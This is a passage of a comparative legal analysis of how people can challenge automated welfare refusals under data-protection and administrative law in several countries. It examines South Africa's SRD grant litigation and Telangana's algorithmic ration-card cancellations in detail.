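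The Act's ordinary rights have a large gap for welfare claimants. People can ask for a summary of their data, and for corrections, where they consented to the processing. But the state can process data for a subsidy or benefit without fresh consent, using databases that the central government has notified for this purpose. The woman could probably see what she wrote on her application form, but she might have no right under the Act to see the entry in the employment register.

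The central government can exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order. A welfare department is unlikely to receive that exemption, but the Act has others. Most of its rights do not apply to the investigation of offences, state bodies need not erase data, and until at least November 2030 the government can exempt any organisation from any provision. The exemptions have little effect for now, because the timetable of November 2025 delayed the rights of access and correction until May 2027.

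*Automated Administration* argued in 2022 that Indian lawyers, judges and policymakers had looked at government data systems mainly in terms of privacy and data protection, which was not enough to answer questions about fair administration. The Act supports this argument, because a person in India who wants reasons has to rely on administrative law.

### The older duty to give reasons

South Africa has the clearest general duty. Section 3 of the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act 2000 (PAJA), which gives effect to the constitutional right, requires a fair procedure when an administrative decision harms someone's rights. The administrator must normally give the person adequate notice of the proposed decision, a reasonable chance to respond, a clear statement of the decision, and notice of any available appeal and of the right to ask for reasons. An administrator may depart from these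 requirements only where it is reasonable and justifiable to do so.

Under section 5 of PAJA, the person can request written reasons within 90 days of learning of the decision, and the administrator has 90 days to give adequate ones. If the administrator gives none, a court will presume that there was no good reason for the decision unless the administrator proves otherwise. South African judges have held that adequate reasons let people understand why the decision went against them and judge whether a finding of fact or an error of law is worth challenging. A reason such as "income above the threshold" fails this test because it doesn't tell people what the finding about their income was based on, so they can't judge whether to challenge it. Adequate reasons may therefore have to include most of what an explanation would.

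Indian courts developed similar duties themselves, under the name of natural justice, and tied them to the constitutional guarantees of equality and personal liberty. An authority must normally hear people before it decides against them, and record its reasons. The extent of the hearing depends on the circumstances, and someone about to lose a benefit usually has a stronger claim to a hearing than someone applying for the first time. But if an authority relies on outside information, fairness generally requires it to let the person respond to that information before deciding. The entry in the employment register is this kind of information, and a refusal on the same day leaves no time to respond.

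Brazil's federal procedure statute, Law 9.784 of 1999, lets people submit arguments and documents before the decision. Article 50 requires authorities to give explicit, clear and consistent reasons, with the facts and legal grounds, whenever they deny or limit a right. Chambers' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, lists reasoned decisions among Brazil's constitutional guarantees.

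Law 9.784 even provides for a modest kind of automation. Under Article 50, an authority that decides many similar matters may use "mechanical means" to reproduce the grounds, provided that this does not harm the rights of the people concerned. An agency can cite this clause to defend its stock phrases. The woman can reply that a phrase that hides the source of the fact harms her right to a defence, and she seems to have the better argument.

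The same statute partly makes up for the veto of human review. Anyone can appeal to the authority that made the decision, which must pass the appeal to a superior if it does not change the decision. Because people hold these offices, a claimant against a public body has a good argument for human review that a bank's customer lacks. However, the superior may only look at the same computer output.

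China has no general administrative procedure law. In *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, an article on when the state may legitimately automate its decisions, Li (李) gives this gap as one argument for authorising systems one field at a time. Separate statutes impose the duties to give notice and reasons. Before imposing a penalty, an authority must state the facts, grounds and legal basis and hear the person's defence. An authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and mention the right to challenge the refusal. National rules on social assistance have required written reasons for refusals since 2014.

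Li would let agencies use software instead of officials to grant benefits if the applicant consents, because this saves applicants paperwork without any new interference. The example is Shenzhen's "instant approval", where the system checks an application and issues the permit with no human involved. The argument is persuasive for approvals, but much less so when the system rejects an applicant who agreed to a faster answer without knowing that an outdated record would decide it.

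Russia has no general procedure code for administrative decisions either. The Constitution obliges authorities to let people see documents that directly affect their rights, unless a law provides otherwise. A 2006 law on citizens' petitions requires authorities to reply on the substance within 30 days. A 2010 law on public services makes agencies publish a full list of grounds for refusing each service, so that officials cannot invent new ones. The list limits arbitrary refusals but encourages agencies to cite an item on it without further explanation. Russian law gives an applicant no general right to a hearing before the refusal.

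In China and Russia, a lawsuit can reveal what the agency would not tell the person, because the agency has to justify its decision in court. If a Chinese agency fails to submit its evidence on time without a good excuse, the court treats it as having no evidence.

### Asking how the system works

Reasons and data rights concern one person's case. Someone has to ask about the system as a whole to find out how often a register is wrong, or how close a name must be for the software to treat it as a match. All five states have laws on access to official information that can be used to request these details.

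A useful request names documents that the agency is likely to have. These include the list of databases it consults, the dates of their last updates, the rules for a match, the contract with the supplier, the results of pre-launch tests, and the number of refusals that officials later reversed. An agency is more likely to refuse a request for "the algorithm" on grounds of trade secrecy or security, and these laws generally do not oblige it to create a document it lacks.

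The legal deadlines for answering information requests are short. Brazilian agencies have 20 days and can take another 10. Indian and South African bodies have 30 days, which South African bodies can extend once by up to 30 more. Russian bodies also have 30 days and can take another 15. Chinese agencies have 20 working days and can take another 20. However, China's rules exempt internal management information and records of discussions within government, which may include much of what an outsider would need to understand an automated system.

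Agencies sometimes cannot answer requests for information because they have not kept track of it. In 2020 a requester asked who had created Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app that India's government was urging everyone to install, and the offices responsible replied that they had no information. India's Central Information Commission, which hears appeals against federal bodies, ordered the officials to explain their evasive replies. In Brazil, someone used the access law in 2019 to request the technical and legal opinions behind the veto of human review. The Presidency withheld them, citing lawyers' professional secrecy.

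India has since narrowed its Right to Information Act, which had been the best tool for Indian claimants. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if its release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they had to release it if the larger public interest justified doing so. The data-protection act replaced these conditions with an exemption for any "information which relates to personal information". Unlike the new data rights, this change took effect immediately, in November 2025.

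A general provision still allows disclosure of exempt information where the public interest outweighs the harm, and the Act still requires authorities to publish details of subsidy beneficiaries. But an official who would rather not answer now has a much simpler ground for refusal. The change mainly hurts journalists and local groups who compare lists of removed beneficiaries with the people living in a village, because every line of those lists is personal information. Aggregate figures and matching rules should remain available. So should a person's own record, although an official who read the exemption literally could refuse even that.

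Section 4 of India's Right to Information Act also requires every public authority to give the people affected the reasons for its administrative decisions, a duty that many claimants overlook. A claimant can use a cheap information request, free for people below the poverty line, to demand reasons for a refusal without hiring a lawyer.

### One refusal under six regimes

In all five states, the woman with the dismissal letter has to deal with both the grant agency and the keeper of the employment register. If she writes only to the register's keeper, she may get her record corrected but receive no grant, and if she writes only to the agency, she may win an appeal but be refused for the same reason at the next check.

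In an EU country she would send the agency an Article 15 request for her data, their source and the logic of the decision. The agency has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. If she hears nothing, she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court. A law authorising the automated refusal must provide for human intervention, so she would also ask for that. National law sets the deadline for appealing against the refusal itself.

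She has the least time in Brazil. Law 9.784 gives her ten days to appeal, unless a special statute sets another period, while an answer to an information request can take 20 or 30 days. She should therefore appeal first, attach the dismissal letter, and ask in the same document for the criteria under Article 20 of the LGPD. She can request access to the register under the habeas data law of 1997, which gives the register's keeper 48 hours to decide. After ten days without a decision, she can bring a habeas data action for the record free of charge. Once the keeper corrects the entry, the LGPD generally requires it to tell the bodies with which it shared the data, so that they make the same correction.

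A Russian applicant would ask the agency for her data and their source, and should get an answer within ten working days. She would object to the automated decision under Article 16 and complain under the public-services law, which gives the agency 15 working days to rule on most complaints. Once she proves an error in the register, its keeper has seven working days to correct it. If nobody answers, she can complain to Roskomnadzor, the state body that supervises data protection, or to a prosecutor. She has three months from the day she learned of the refusal to go to court, so she cannot wait for every reply.

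In India she would file a right-to-information request asking the welfare department for its reasons and the record it used. Silence for 30 days counts as a refusal, and she can then appeal to a senior officer, who has 30 days to decide, or 45 if the officer records reasons for the delay. The next appeal goes to an information commission, which has no deadline. This process can get her information, but none of these officials can award the grant. To seek the grant, she needs the scheme's own grievance procedure or a petition to the High Court.

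A Chinese applicant can expect written reasons from the county civil affairs bureau and can demand an explanation under the PIPL, which requires a "timely" response but sets no deadline. If the bureau rejects the demand, the PIPL lets her sue, but it is probably better to request administrative reconsideration of the refusal within 60 days and attach the letter. The reviewing authority normally has 60 days to decide. Finding the source of the error may be harder, since Wang describes fragmented data and poor sharing between agencies as decades-old problems. The bureau may be using an old copy of a register that another office has already corrected.

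South Africa allows a long time for both requesting and providing reasons. Even if a refused applicant requests reasons from SASSA, the social security agency, on the day of the refusal, three monthly payment dates may pass before the answer is due. A request for the record itself under the access-to-information act should take 30 days, and she can complain to the Information Regulator if she receives no response. The presumption that SASSA had no good reason is valuable, but it helps her only in judicial review, which she must generally seek within 180 days and only after using any internal appeal.

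The table sets out what the law provides for this refusal, assuming that software made it alone by matching her name with the register.

| | Notice that software decided | Logic | Personal data | Human review | Ability to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, except for some data sharing under a specific law | Yes, within one month, or three if complex | Yes, with the source, in the same period | Yes, unless a law validly restricts it | National appeal and courts; data-protection authority |
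| Brazil | Only general information on the agency's website | Criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets | Yes; she can sue after ten days without a decision | Review, but the LGPD does not require a human | Appeal, normally within ten days; courts |
| Russia | Yes, through the duty to explain the procedure | The procedure, not the result in her case | Yes, with the source, in ten working days | Answer to an objection in 30 days, not necessarily by a human | Complaint to the agency; court within three months |
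| India | No | No separate right; reasons through an information request in 30 days | Through an information request; new right due in May 2027, with gaps | No separate right | Grievance procedure; High Court |
| China | A general duty of transparency, with exceptions for state organs | Explanation on demand, with no fixed deadline | Yes, unless secrecy or official duties prevent it | She can refuse a solely automated decision; the next step is unclear | Reconsideration within 60 days; court |
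| South Africa | No; only notice of the decision and of the right to reasons | Probably not under POPIA; written reasons within 90 days | Yes, normally within 30 days | Probably not under POPIA | Any internal appeal; High Court, generally within 180 days |

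## Contesting a grant refused by data checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have almost no income. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). SASSA, the social security agency, uses software to check applicants against government databases and bank records. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared most of this process unconstitutional. The government appealed, which normally suspends a High Court order, and the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026.

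The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, started the case in July 2023. They challenged the regulations behind the refusals rather than an individual refusal. Judge Leonard Twala's ruling, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), also describes in detail how the system works.

### From the online form to the appeal

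The government created the grant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, under disaster legislation. In April 2022 the minister of social development moved it under the ordinary Social Assistance Act, made applications online-only and set an income threshold of R350 per person per month. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the new rules in court that June. The minister settled and raised the threshold to R624, in line with the food poverty line at the time. The threshold has not changed since August 2022, although the food poverty line has reached R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026).

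Applicants start by completing an online form. They declare that they have insufficient means and answer questions about how they get by and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts and help from anyone. They can attach only the documents requested, so they can report a gift but cannot attach evidence of what it was for.

The software then looks for the applicant in several government databases, including those of the Department of Home Affairs, the tax service, the student aid scheme and the Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF), which insures workers against losing their jobs. A match may mean the applicant has a salary, a bursary or some other income. But it may also come from a job that ended two years ago, because people often stay in these databases after they stop working or studying.

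SASSA also checks with the applicant's bank every month, and refuses the grant for any month in which deposits come to more than R624. Someone who has received the grant since January can therefore lose it in May without having applied for anything new.

The database and bank checks can contradict each other. For example, the UIF may list a man as employed although his bank account has received no money for months. The April 2022 regulations treated the bank check as conclusive, which should have helped him. The later version that Twala examined lists the checks without ranking them, though he wrote that the bank check still took precedence. Even so, grant applicants told the court under oath that SASSA had refused them because of a database entry, without finding out whether the entry was correct.

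A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. The regulations barred any evidence on appeal that the applicant had not given SASSA with the application. The application form had no place for such evidence, so the tribunal could consider almost no document that could have proved the refusal wrong.

### A gift of R900

Suppose Nomsa, who is 34 and lives in a village in Limpopo province, has no job or other income. In May a cousin in Johannesburg sends R900 to her account for repairs to her mother's roof. She pays the builder the same day and has nothing left to live on. SASSA still refuses her the R370 grant because her deposits for May are R276 above the threshold.

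The government thinks a refusal like this is usually correct. The National Treasury uses almost the same example in its appeal papers, which are summarised in GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. It says someone who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next should be refused in the first month and paid in the second. The Treasury defines income and financial support as "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive". This is a reasonable definition for emergency relief, but the bank check does not apply it. The check adds up deposits, so it counts money that Nomsa had to give the builder and could not live on.

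The monthly test can also result in a poorer person receiving less grant money over a year. A man who earns R600 every month from odd jobs has an annual income of R7,200, qualifies all twelve times and receives R4,440 in grants. Nomsa's income for the whole year is R900, an eighth of his, but she qualifies only eleven times and receives R4,070.

Nomsa has a message from her cousin and a receipt from the builder, but under the rules Twala examined, she could not submit either on appeal. She could request written reasons under PAJA, the administrative justice statute, but she would probably learn only that R900 had arrived, which she already knows. She cannot correct her data either, because the bank recorded the deposit accurately.

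Nomsa therefore needs two changes to the rules: the tribunal has to accept her documents, and the law has to stop counting gifts as income. With only the first change, a woman who had spent a R900 gift from her cousin on food would lose, and Nomsa might too. With only the second, Nomsa could not show the tribunal that the money was a gift.

### How many refusals are wrong

The court record contains several figures of varying quality. Nobody in the case seems to have checked a random sample of refusals, which an auditor could do.

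Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, when the new regulations came in, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Neither side disputed these numbers. Most of the application and approval figures the court applicants used come from SASSA's briefings to Parliament, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023).

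Twala attributed the fall to the stricter criteria. But SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. The lower threshold may have discouraged people from applying. The minister also issued the regulations only on 22 April, which may have left little time to apply that month.

By March 2023 applications had recovered to about 14 million, although people still had to apply online. The online-only rule therefore cannot explain most of the fall in April 2022, though it may exclude people who have never been able to apply. SASSA approved 8.3 million of the 14 million, or 59%. The approval rate had fallen by ten percentage points even though the threshold was now much higher. Stricter checks could explain this, but so could more applicants who did not qualify.

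Some accounts of the case give a larger fall. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) compares 16 million beneficiaries at the start with 5.6 million in 2022, and Twala also wrote that more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. The 16 million may be a total for everyone who received the grant at some point, since the applicants' lawyers, in the Socio-Economic Rights Institute's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, give close to 16 million as the peak number of applications in a month, so the drop from 10.9 million is the safer comparison.

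The best-known error estimate is that SASSA wrongly refused about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. It comes from an October 2021 report that the judgment credits to the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit and a team at the Treasury. Officials told the researchers that the employment data were more than one to two years old. Many South Africans move in and out of work within that time, so the researchers inferred that the data must be wrong for a large share of applicants. The estimated 4.5 million wrongful refusals could account for almost all refusals at the time.

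The estimate was calculated from the age of the data, not from a count of mistaken refusals. It also predates the R624 threshold and the April 2022 rules. Twala recorded it as part of the applicants' argument but did not adopt it as a finding, which was unnecessary because both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The estimate gives good reason to think that wrongful exclusion was common in 2021, but it is not a reliable measure of the exact rate today.

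The applicants' advocate, Jason Brickhill, gave a similar figure at the appeal hearing, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. He said that some sources put wrongful exclusions as high as 33%, and that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them.

If the tribunal only looks at the data that led to the refusal, it will nearly always reach the same result, whether or not the data are correct. The 99% figure is therefore strong evidence that the appeal corrects few wrong refusals, though it tells us little about how many refusals are wrong. A government lawyer could argue that people lose because SASSA was right to refuse them, which would be persuasive if the tribunal looked at new evidence.

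Approval does not guarantee payment either. Both sides agreed that between 10% and 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical problems and people who had not updated their bank details or phone numbers. During the hearing, its lawyers submitted a document showing that the number of unpaid applicants had fallen from over a million to hundreds of thousands. Twala admitted the document but found that it confirmed the problem and did not explain what SASSA was doing about it. Brickhill told the appeal court that 5% of approved beneficiaries had remained unpaid for two years. That would be about 425,000 people if he meant 5% of the 8.5 million then approved.

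### The High Court's ruling

The government's lawyers argued that the SRD grant was a temporary measure, so the state could treat it differently from other grants. Twala disagreed. The grant now falls under the same Act as the child support grant, and he held that the two have the same legal status. SASSA lets people apply for other grants in person, so it had to justify denying SRD applicants that choice.

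He accepted that a state paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error. But the safeguards must be reasonable, and the state may not use them to save money by excluding people who qualify. He applied this principle to each part of the system.

The government had said that anyone could apply online by borrowing a smartphone from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their chief. Twala called the chief's phone irrelevant because many poor people have no phone or computer and the network in remote areas may fail. He ordered that the words "or at the offices of the Agency" be read into the regulation, which would let people apply at SASSA offices.

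He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money that benefits the person and that they have a legal right to receive. One-off gifts count as neither. Under these definitions, Nomsa had no income for May, and neither did a woman who spends her cousin's R900 on food.

Twala refused the applicants' request to strike out the questions about gifts and other help. They had argued that the answers would include money that is not income. He found the questions legitimate, as long as SASSA leaves out such money when it applies the threshold.

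Twala declared the provision for database checks invalid. The government had said that applicants should keep their entries up to date, which he called "absurd" because the databases belong to the government. He also relied on affidavits from people whom SASSA had refused because their names appeared in a database, and noted that the government had not contradicted this evidence. The Institute for Economic Justice says that 79 grant applicants gave affidavits.

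He also struck down the bank check. It counts every deposit, whatever its purpose, and some people have no account or share one with relatives. He wrote that SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports. He held that the check, "which is fully automated", was unfair and unreasonable and violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala deleted the word "not" from the rule on new evidence, so that applicants "may" submit it. He added that a wider appeal would not be enough on its own, because people would wait too long for a decision. He criticised leaving officials to choose between the checks when they conflict, but made no separate order on this. With both checks invalid, officials would no longer need to rank them.

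Twala also declared it unlawful to leave approved applicants unpaid and gave SASSA four months to produce a plan to end the delays. He struck down a rule that let SASSA stop paying once the annual budget ran out. He declared the R624 threshold and the R370 payment invalid and gave the minister four months to plan increases. The government had asked for about two years to fix any defects, which Twala considered too long for people who do not know where their next meal will come from.

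The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala's most serious finding was that it had designed the barriers to keep the others out. The budget history gives this finding some support. The Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion in 2023/24, after approvals had fallen, and then to R33.6 billion after SASSA had spent less than expected. If the checks exclude people who qualify, spending falls, which then seems to justify a smaller budget.

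Still, Twala often inferred the purpose of a rule from its effect. An online form may reduce the number of applicants because officials wanted that result, or because they did not think about villages without good internet. The appeal court could probably reject his finding on motive more easily than any other part of his reasoning and uphold the rest, because refusing people based on data the state knows is unreliable is unreasonable whatever the motive.

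### Constitutional rights and automation

The applicants won on constitutional rights. The court did not apply or discuss section 71 of POPIA, the data-protection act's restriction on automated decisions, and it considered PAJA only in connection with remedies. Section 71 would have been an awkward basis for the case anyway, because it is limited to profiling.

Twala mentioned that the bank check was fully automated, but he objected to what it counted, and the absence of an official did not decide the case. A clerk who added up Nomsa's deposits and compared them with R624 would have made the same mistake. The ruling is therefore most useful to people who can show that a check uses bad data or the wrong test. It is less useful to someone who objects only that no human looked at their case, or whose dispute does not concern social assistance, such as a person with a blocked identity number.

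### The state's case

The Treasury, SASSA and the Department of Social Development defend the checks mainly as protection against fraud and waste. If SASSA relied on applicants' own statements, people with undeclared earnings could claim the grant, and the money would not reach those who need it more. The Treasury argued in the High Court that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as a bank check. This argument is serious because Twala's order removes both the bank and database checks, which would leave only the applicant's declaration and the questionnaire from the methods listed in the regulations.

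The applicants had offered Twala a less drastic alternative for the bank check. SASSA would have had six months to report on how it could fix the faults, and would have had to disregard the bank results until the court was satisfied. This would also have left a gap in the checks, but only a temporary one, and SASSA would have had a way to restore them. Twala granted the stronger order they had asked for first.

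The second argument is scale. The system holds about 15 million people, and the state's advocate, Herman van Eeden, told the appeal court that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 15 million people every month, SASSA would need over 15,000 of them, assuming each works 160 hours a month. But spending ten minutes on each of a million appeals would take about 1,000 officials. That would be expensive but possible, and better data would reduce the number of appeals. Scale is therefore a good reason to automate the first decision, but a weaker reason to deny people human review afterwards.

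The Treasury estimated that paying 16.8 million recipients would cost R70.6 billion a year even without a higher payment, according to GroundUp, compared with a total of R35.2 billion in March 2025. The estimate seems to use the old R350 payment, since the cost at R370 would be R74.6 billion. Paying 18 million people an amount adjusted for inflation would cost R93.5 billion. The Treasury says the money would have to come from taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere, and that elected politicians, not judges, should make that choice.

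The state has a strong argument that judges should not set the value of a grant. Twala largely accepted this, and ordered a plan for increases without naming an amount. But cost is a poor defence of inaccurate checks. As Brickhill argued at the appeal hearing, if Parliament cannot afford to support everyone with an income below R624, the government can lower the threshold openly and answer to voters for it. A faulty database also saves money, but by refusing people whose entries are outdated, regardless of their need.

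The department also argued that online access was not a real barrier, because the applicants had relied on complaints that people posted on X, formerly Twitter. But people without internet access could not have posted there, so the complaints show only that those who posted them had access.

The state presents the appeal as the safeguard against wrongful exclusion. The Treasury told the High Court that the minister could widen the appeal to admit new evidence, and that this would resolve both mistaken refusals and conflicts between the checks. At the appeal hearing, van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people. He said that SASSA tells them why they were refused, that they can then correct the information in the relevant database, and that the tribunal checks the databases again.

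This would help a man whom the UIF still lists as employed, if the UIF corrects its records before the tribunal checks them. He would have to deal with two bodies online while living without the grant. It would not help Nomsa, because her bank record is already accurate.

### The Supreme Court of Appeal

In March 2025 Twala gave the government leave to appeal against the whole ruling. The applicants wanted him to limit the appeal to some of the orders, but he thought splitting the case would delay it. His decision let the government appeal even against the order on new evidence, although its own lawyers had conceded that the old rule was too narrow. The minister could change that rule without waiting for the court.

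The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026. The judges repeatedly asked whether the system was unfair to vulnerable people. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help people who cannot afford even a cellphone, and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres, email assistance and outreach programmes. Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices. He also said that SASSA could keep its online system and add in-person applications for the minority who cannot apply online.

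Much of the hearing was about money. GroundUp reports that Marcus put the cost of what the applicants wanted at R93 billion to R139 billion, while Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Brickhill objected that the state was presenting the most expensive options without context. He said the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1% of spending on social assistance, and that his clients wanted further increases of roughly that size. He added that the department itself had considered raising the grant to between R430 and R663 in 2023.

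Gaertner explains in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* that the judges also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, which is an outsider to the dispute who offers arguments that may help them. Its counsel argued that an automated decision about "survival support" requires intelligible reasons specific to the person, and that a bare online rejection falls below the constitutional minimum. In the passages that Roberts quotes, counsel relied on constitutional rights, not on section 71 of POPIA.

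If the court accepts this argument, it could help people refused by other automated systems. SASSA would have to tell Nomsa which deposit counted against her, and tell the man in the UIF's records which employer and dates the database showed. Both explanations would be easy to produce, since the software must already have that information to refuse their applications.

The judges reserved judgment. One option is to uphold the finding that the checks are unlawful but suspend its effect while the government fixes them. The state has asked for at least 12 months if it loses, and it has a reasonable case for some delay because Twala's order, read literally, invalidates the R370 payment at once without setting another amount. But a suspension would leave people like Nomsa under the old rules for another year unless the court ordered temporary protection, such as an appeal that accepts new evidence.

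The delay has also held up a permanent policy of basic income support. Damons reports that the Department of Social Development has finished its work on the policy, but that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the court. The department still hopes to send the policy to the cabinet for final approval by the end of March 2027. Meanwhile, the government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028.

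The checks may also be spreading to other grants. GroundUp's *Budget* quotes the Treasury as placing conditions on SASSA's operating funds to control costs, for example through "improved biometric and income verification". The Institute for Economic Justice says that SASSA is under pressure to use the same bank and database checks for children's, disability and old-age grants. If the court upholds Twala's reasoning about the checks, SASSA will find it hard to defend using them for those grants, because a pensioner, too, can receive a deposit that is meant to pay for someone else's roof.

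## Contesting removal from ration and voter rolls in India

Nomsa lost her grant over a deposit that did reach her account, but families in the southern Indian state of Telangana have gone without subsidised food because software wrongly recorded them as owning a stranger's car. India's Election Commission has since used software to look for suspicious entries on the voter rolls, flagging about 13.6 million people in West Bengal alone.

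A ration card lets a household buy grain at a token price under the National Food Security Act of 2013, which covers about two-thirds of the population. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, Telangana gives the card to the oldest woman in a family that earns less than 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) a year in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city. The family must not own a car or a business, and no member may hold a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and reading documents.

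### How software decides that two records are one person

In 2016 Telangana began to use Samagra Vedika, a system that a private company, Posidex Technologies, had built for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. It combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Clerks have spelled the same names and addresses differently, so the software estimates whether records in different databases belong to the same person, a process called entity resolution.

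According to Amnesty International, which studied the technology, the software first cleans the data and discards pairs of records that clearly do not match. It then compares the remaining pairs field by field and scores how likely each pair is to describe the same person. Samagra Vedika appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, though some databases lack some of these. The software groups records that score above a chosen threshold into one profile. An ordinary eligibility rule then disqualifies the family if the profile contains a car.

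For example, Ahmed Khan pulls a rickshaw, and Ahmed Ali Khan, who lives nearby, drives a car. Suppose the software gives up to 50 points for the name, 30 for the address and 20 for the date of birth, and ignores any field that is blank. (Posidex has not published its method, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

| Field | Ration-card record | Vehicle record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ahmed Khan | Ahmed Ali Khan | 40 of 50 |
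| Address | 17-2-451, Yakutpura | 17-2-415, Yakutpura | 27 of 30 |
| Date of birth | blank | 4 March 1969 | ignored |

The pair scores 67 of the 80 available points, or 84%. With a threshold of 80%, the car enters Khan's profile and his wife loses her ration card. A threshold of 90% would protect her, but it would also miss a woman who does own a car and scores 81% because she appears as "N. Lakshmi" on her ration card and "Narasimha Lakshmi" in the vehicle register. Any threshold low enough to accept Lakshmi's true match would also accept Khan's false one, because his scores higher. Better data could separate the two cases. If Khan's ration record contained his own date of birth, the pair would earn none of the 20 points for that field and its score would fall to 67%.

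Amnesty argues that a state that pays for such a system has to justify the expense by finding fraud, which encourages it to accept more false matches. This is plausible but hard to check, because the threshold is secret. Amnesty spent a year trying to test Posidex's general matching product with made-up records, but access cost too much. When journalists requested the source code and data formats, Telangana's IT department refused, saying the company had "rights over" them.

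### What Bismillah Bee had to prove

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a local business and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016 and took more than four years to decide on her application for a new one. It refused the application in 2021 because it had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer, to a car owned by a man called Syed Hyder Ali. It is unclear why the state cancelled the original card, and the false match may not have been the reason.

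Bee had to prove to the officials handling her application that her husband did not own a car, which was difficult because people don't have papers for cars they don't own. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, but refused her again, saying the family's income was too high. The journalists found that this was also untrue. Bee now had to disprove a new claim, which is hard for someone who peels garlic for a living and is unlikely to have payslips.

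Telangana's procedure required officials to verify applications physically and let them overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. Officials who agreed with the software needed neither, so agreeing was less work, and it was also safer if the family later turned out to be rich. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, the newsroom whose reporter followed Bee's case, that they go by the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". In practice the software determined the outcome of such cases, even though an official made the formal decision. If the rule had required evidence to refuse a family, rather than to accept it, refusing would have been more work.

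Bismillah Bee and at least four other women went to the Telangana High Court. In November 2023 it found two of them eligible, including Maher Bee, whose family the state had also refused over a car. Her husband could not drive because polio had paralysed his leg. But the court said only that she would be eligible when the state next issued cards. Until then she had to keep buying rice at 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. Some of it was ration rice that dealers had diverted. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024. The next large distribution of new cards came in 2025.

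### The Supreme Court's order to visit households

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Al Jazeera investigation. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these decisions, because the state introduced it to the food programme only in 2016, as a pilot. The totals also include families who had become ineligible.

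S.Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in the High Court in 2020. The court dismissed the petition in March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. This was a poor reason, since Masood's complaint was that the state had cancelled the cards without hearing the families, and the end of the lockdown did not restore the cards.

S Q Masood appealed against the dismissal of his challenge to Telangana's cancellation of ration cards. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court called the dismissal "cryptic" and ordered the state to verify in the field all of the roughly 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. It also told the state to consider cardholders' complaints without delay, and required the chief secretary to explain under oath what checks officials had made before the cancellations.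 The judges told the state's lawyer, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022). The state argued that it had acted as part of a nationwide exercise, according to Deccan Herald.

The short order did not restore any cards while officials checked them, declare the cancellations unlawful or address how the software matched people. A family whose card the state had wrongly cancelled in 2016 therefore remained without one until officials reviewed its case.

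The state's published figures also suggest that it did less than the Court had asked. The order covered every cancelled card, whether or not the family applied for verification, but the figures count only applications. The state received 491,899 applications and had processed 205,734 by July 2022. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Families whose applications were approved could get their cards back, but the figures do not show how many did.

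The 15,471 approvals amount to 0.8% of all the cancelled cards, which is a safer minimum for the share wrongly cancelled than the 7.5% given in the investigation. The 7.5% figure is the success rate among people who applied and got an answer, and about 1.4 million cancelled cards led to no application. Some of those families probably knew they did not qualify, while others may never have heard of the review. Even the 0.8% figure assumes that the families approved in 2022 had also qualified when they lost their cards. The true share could be much higher, particularly if officials used the same software to check the applications.

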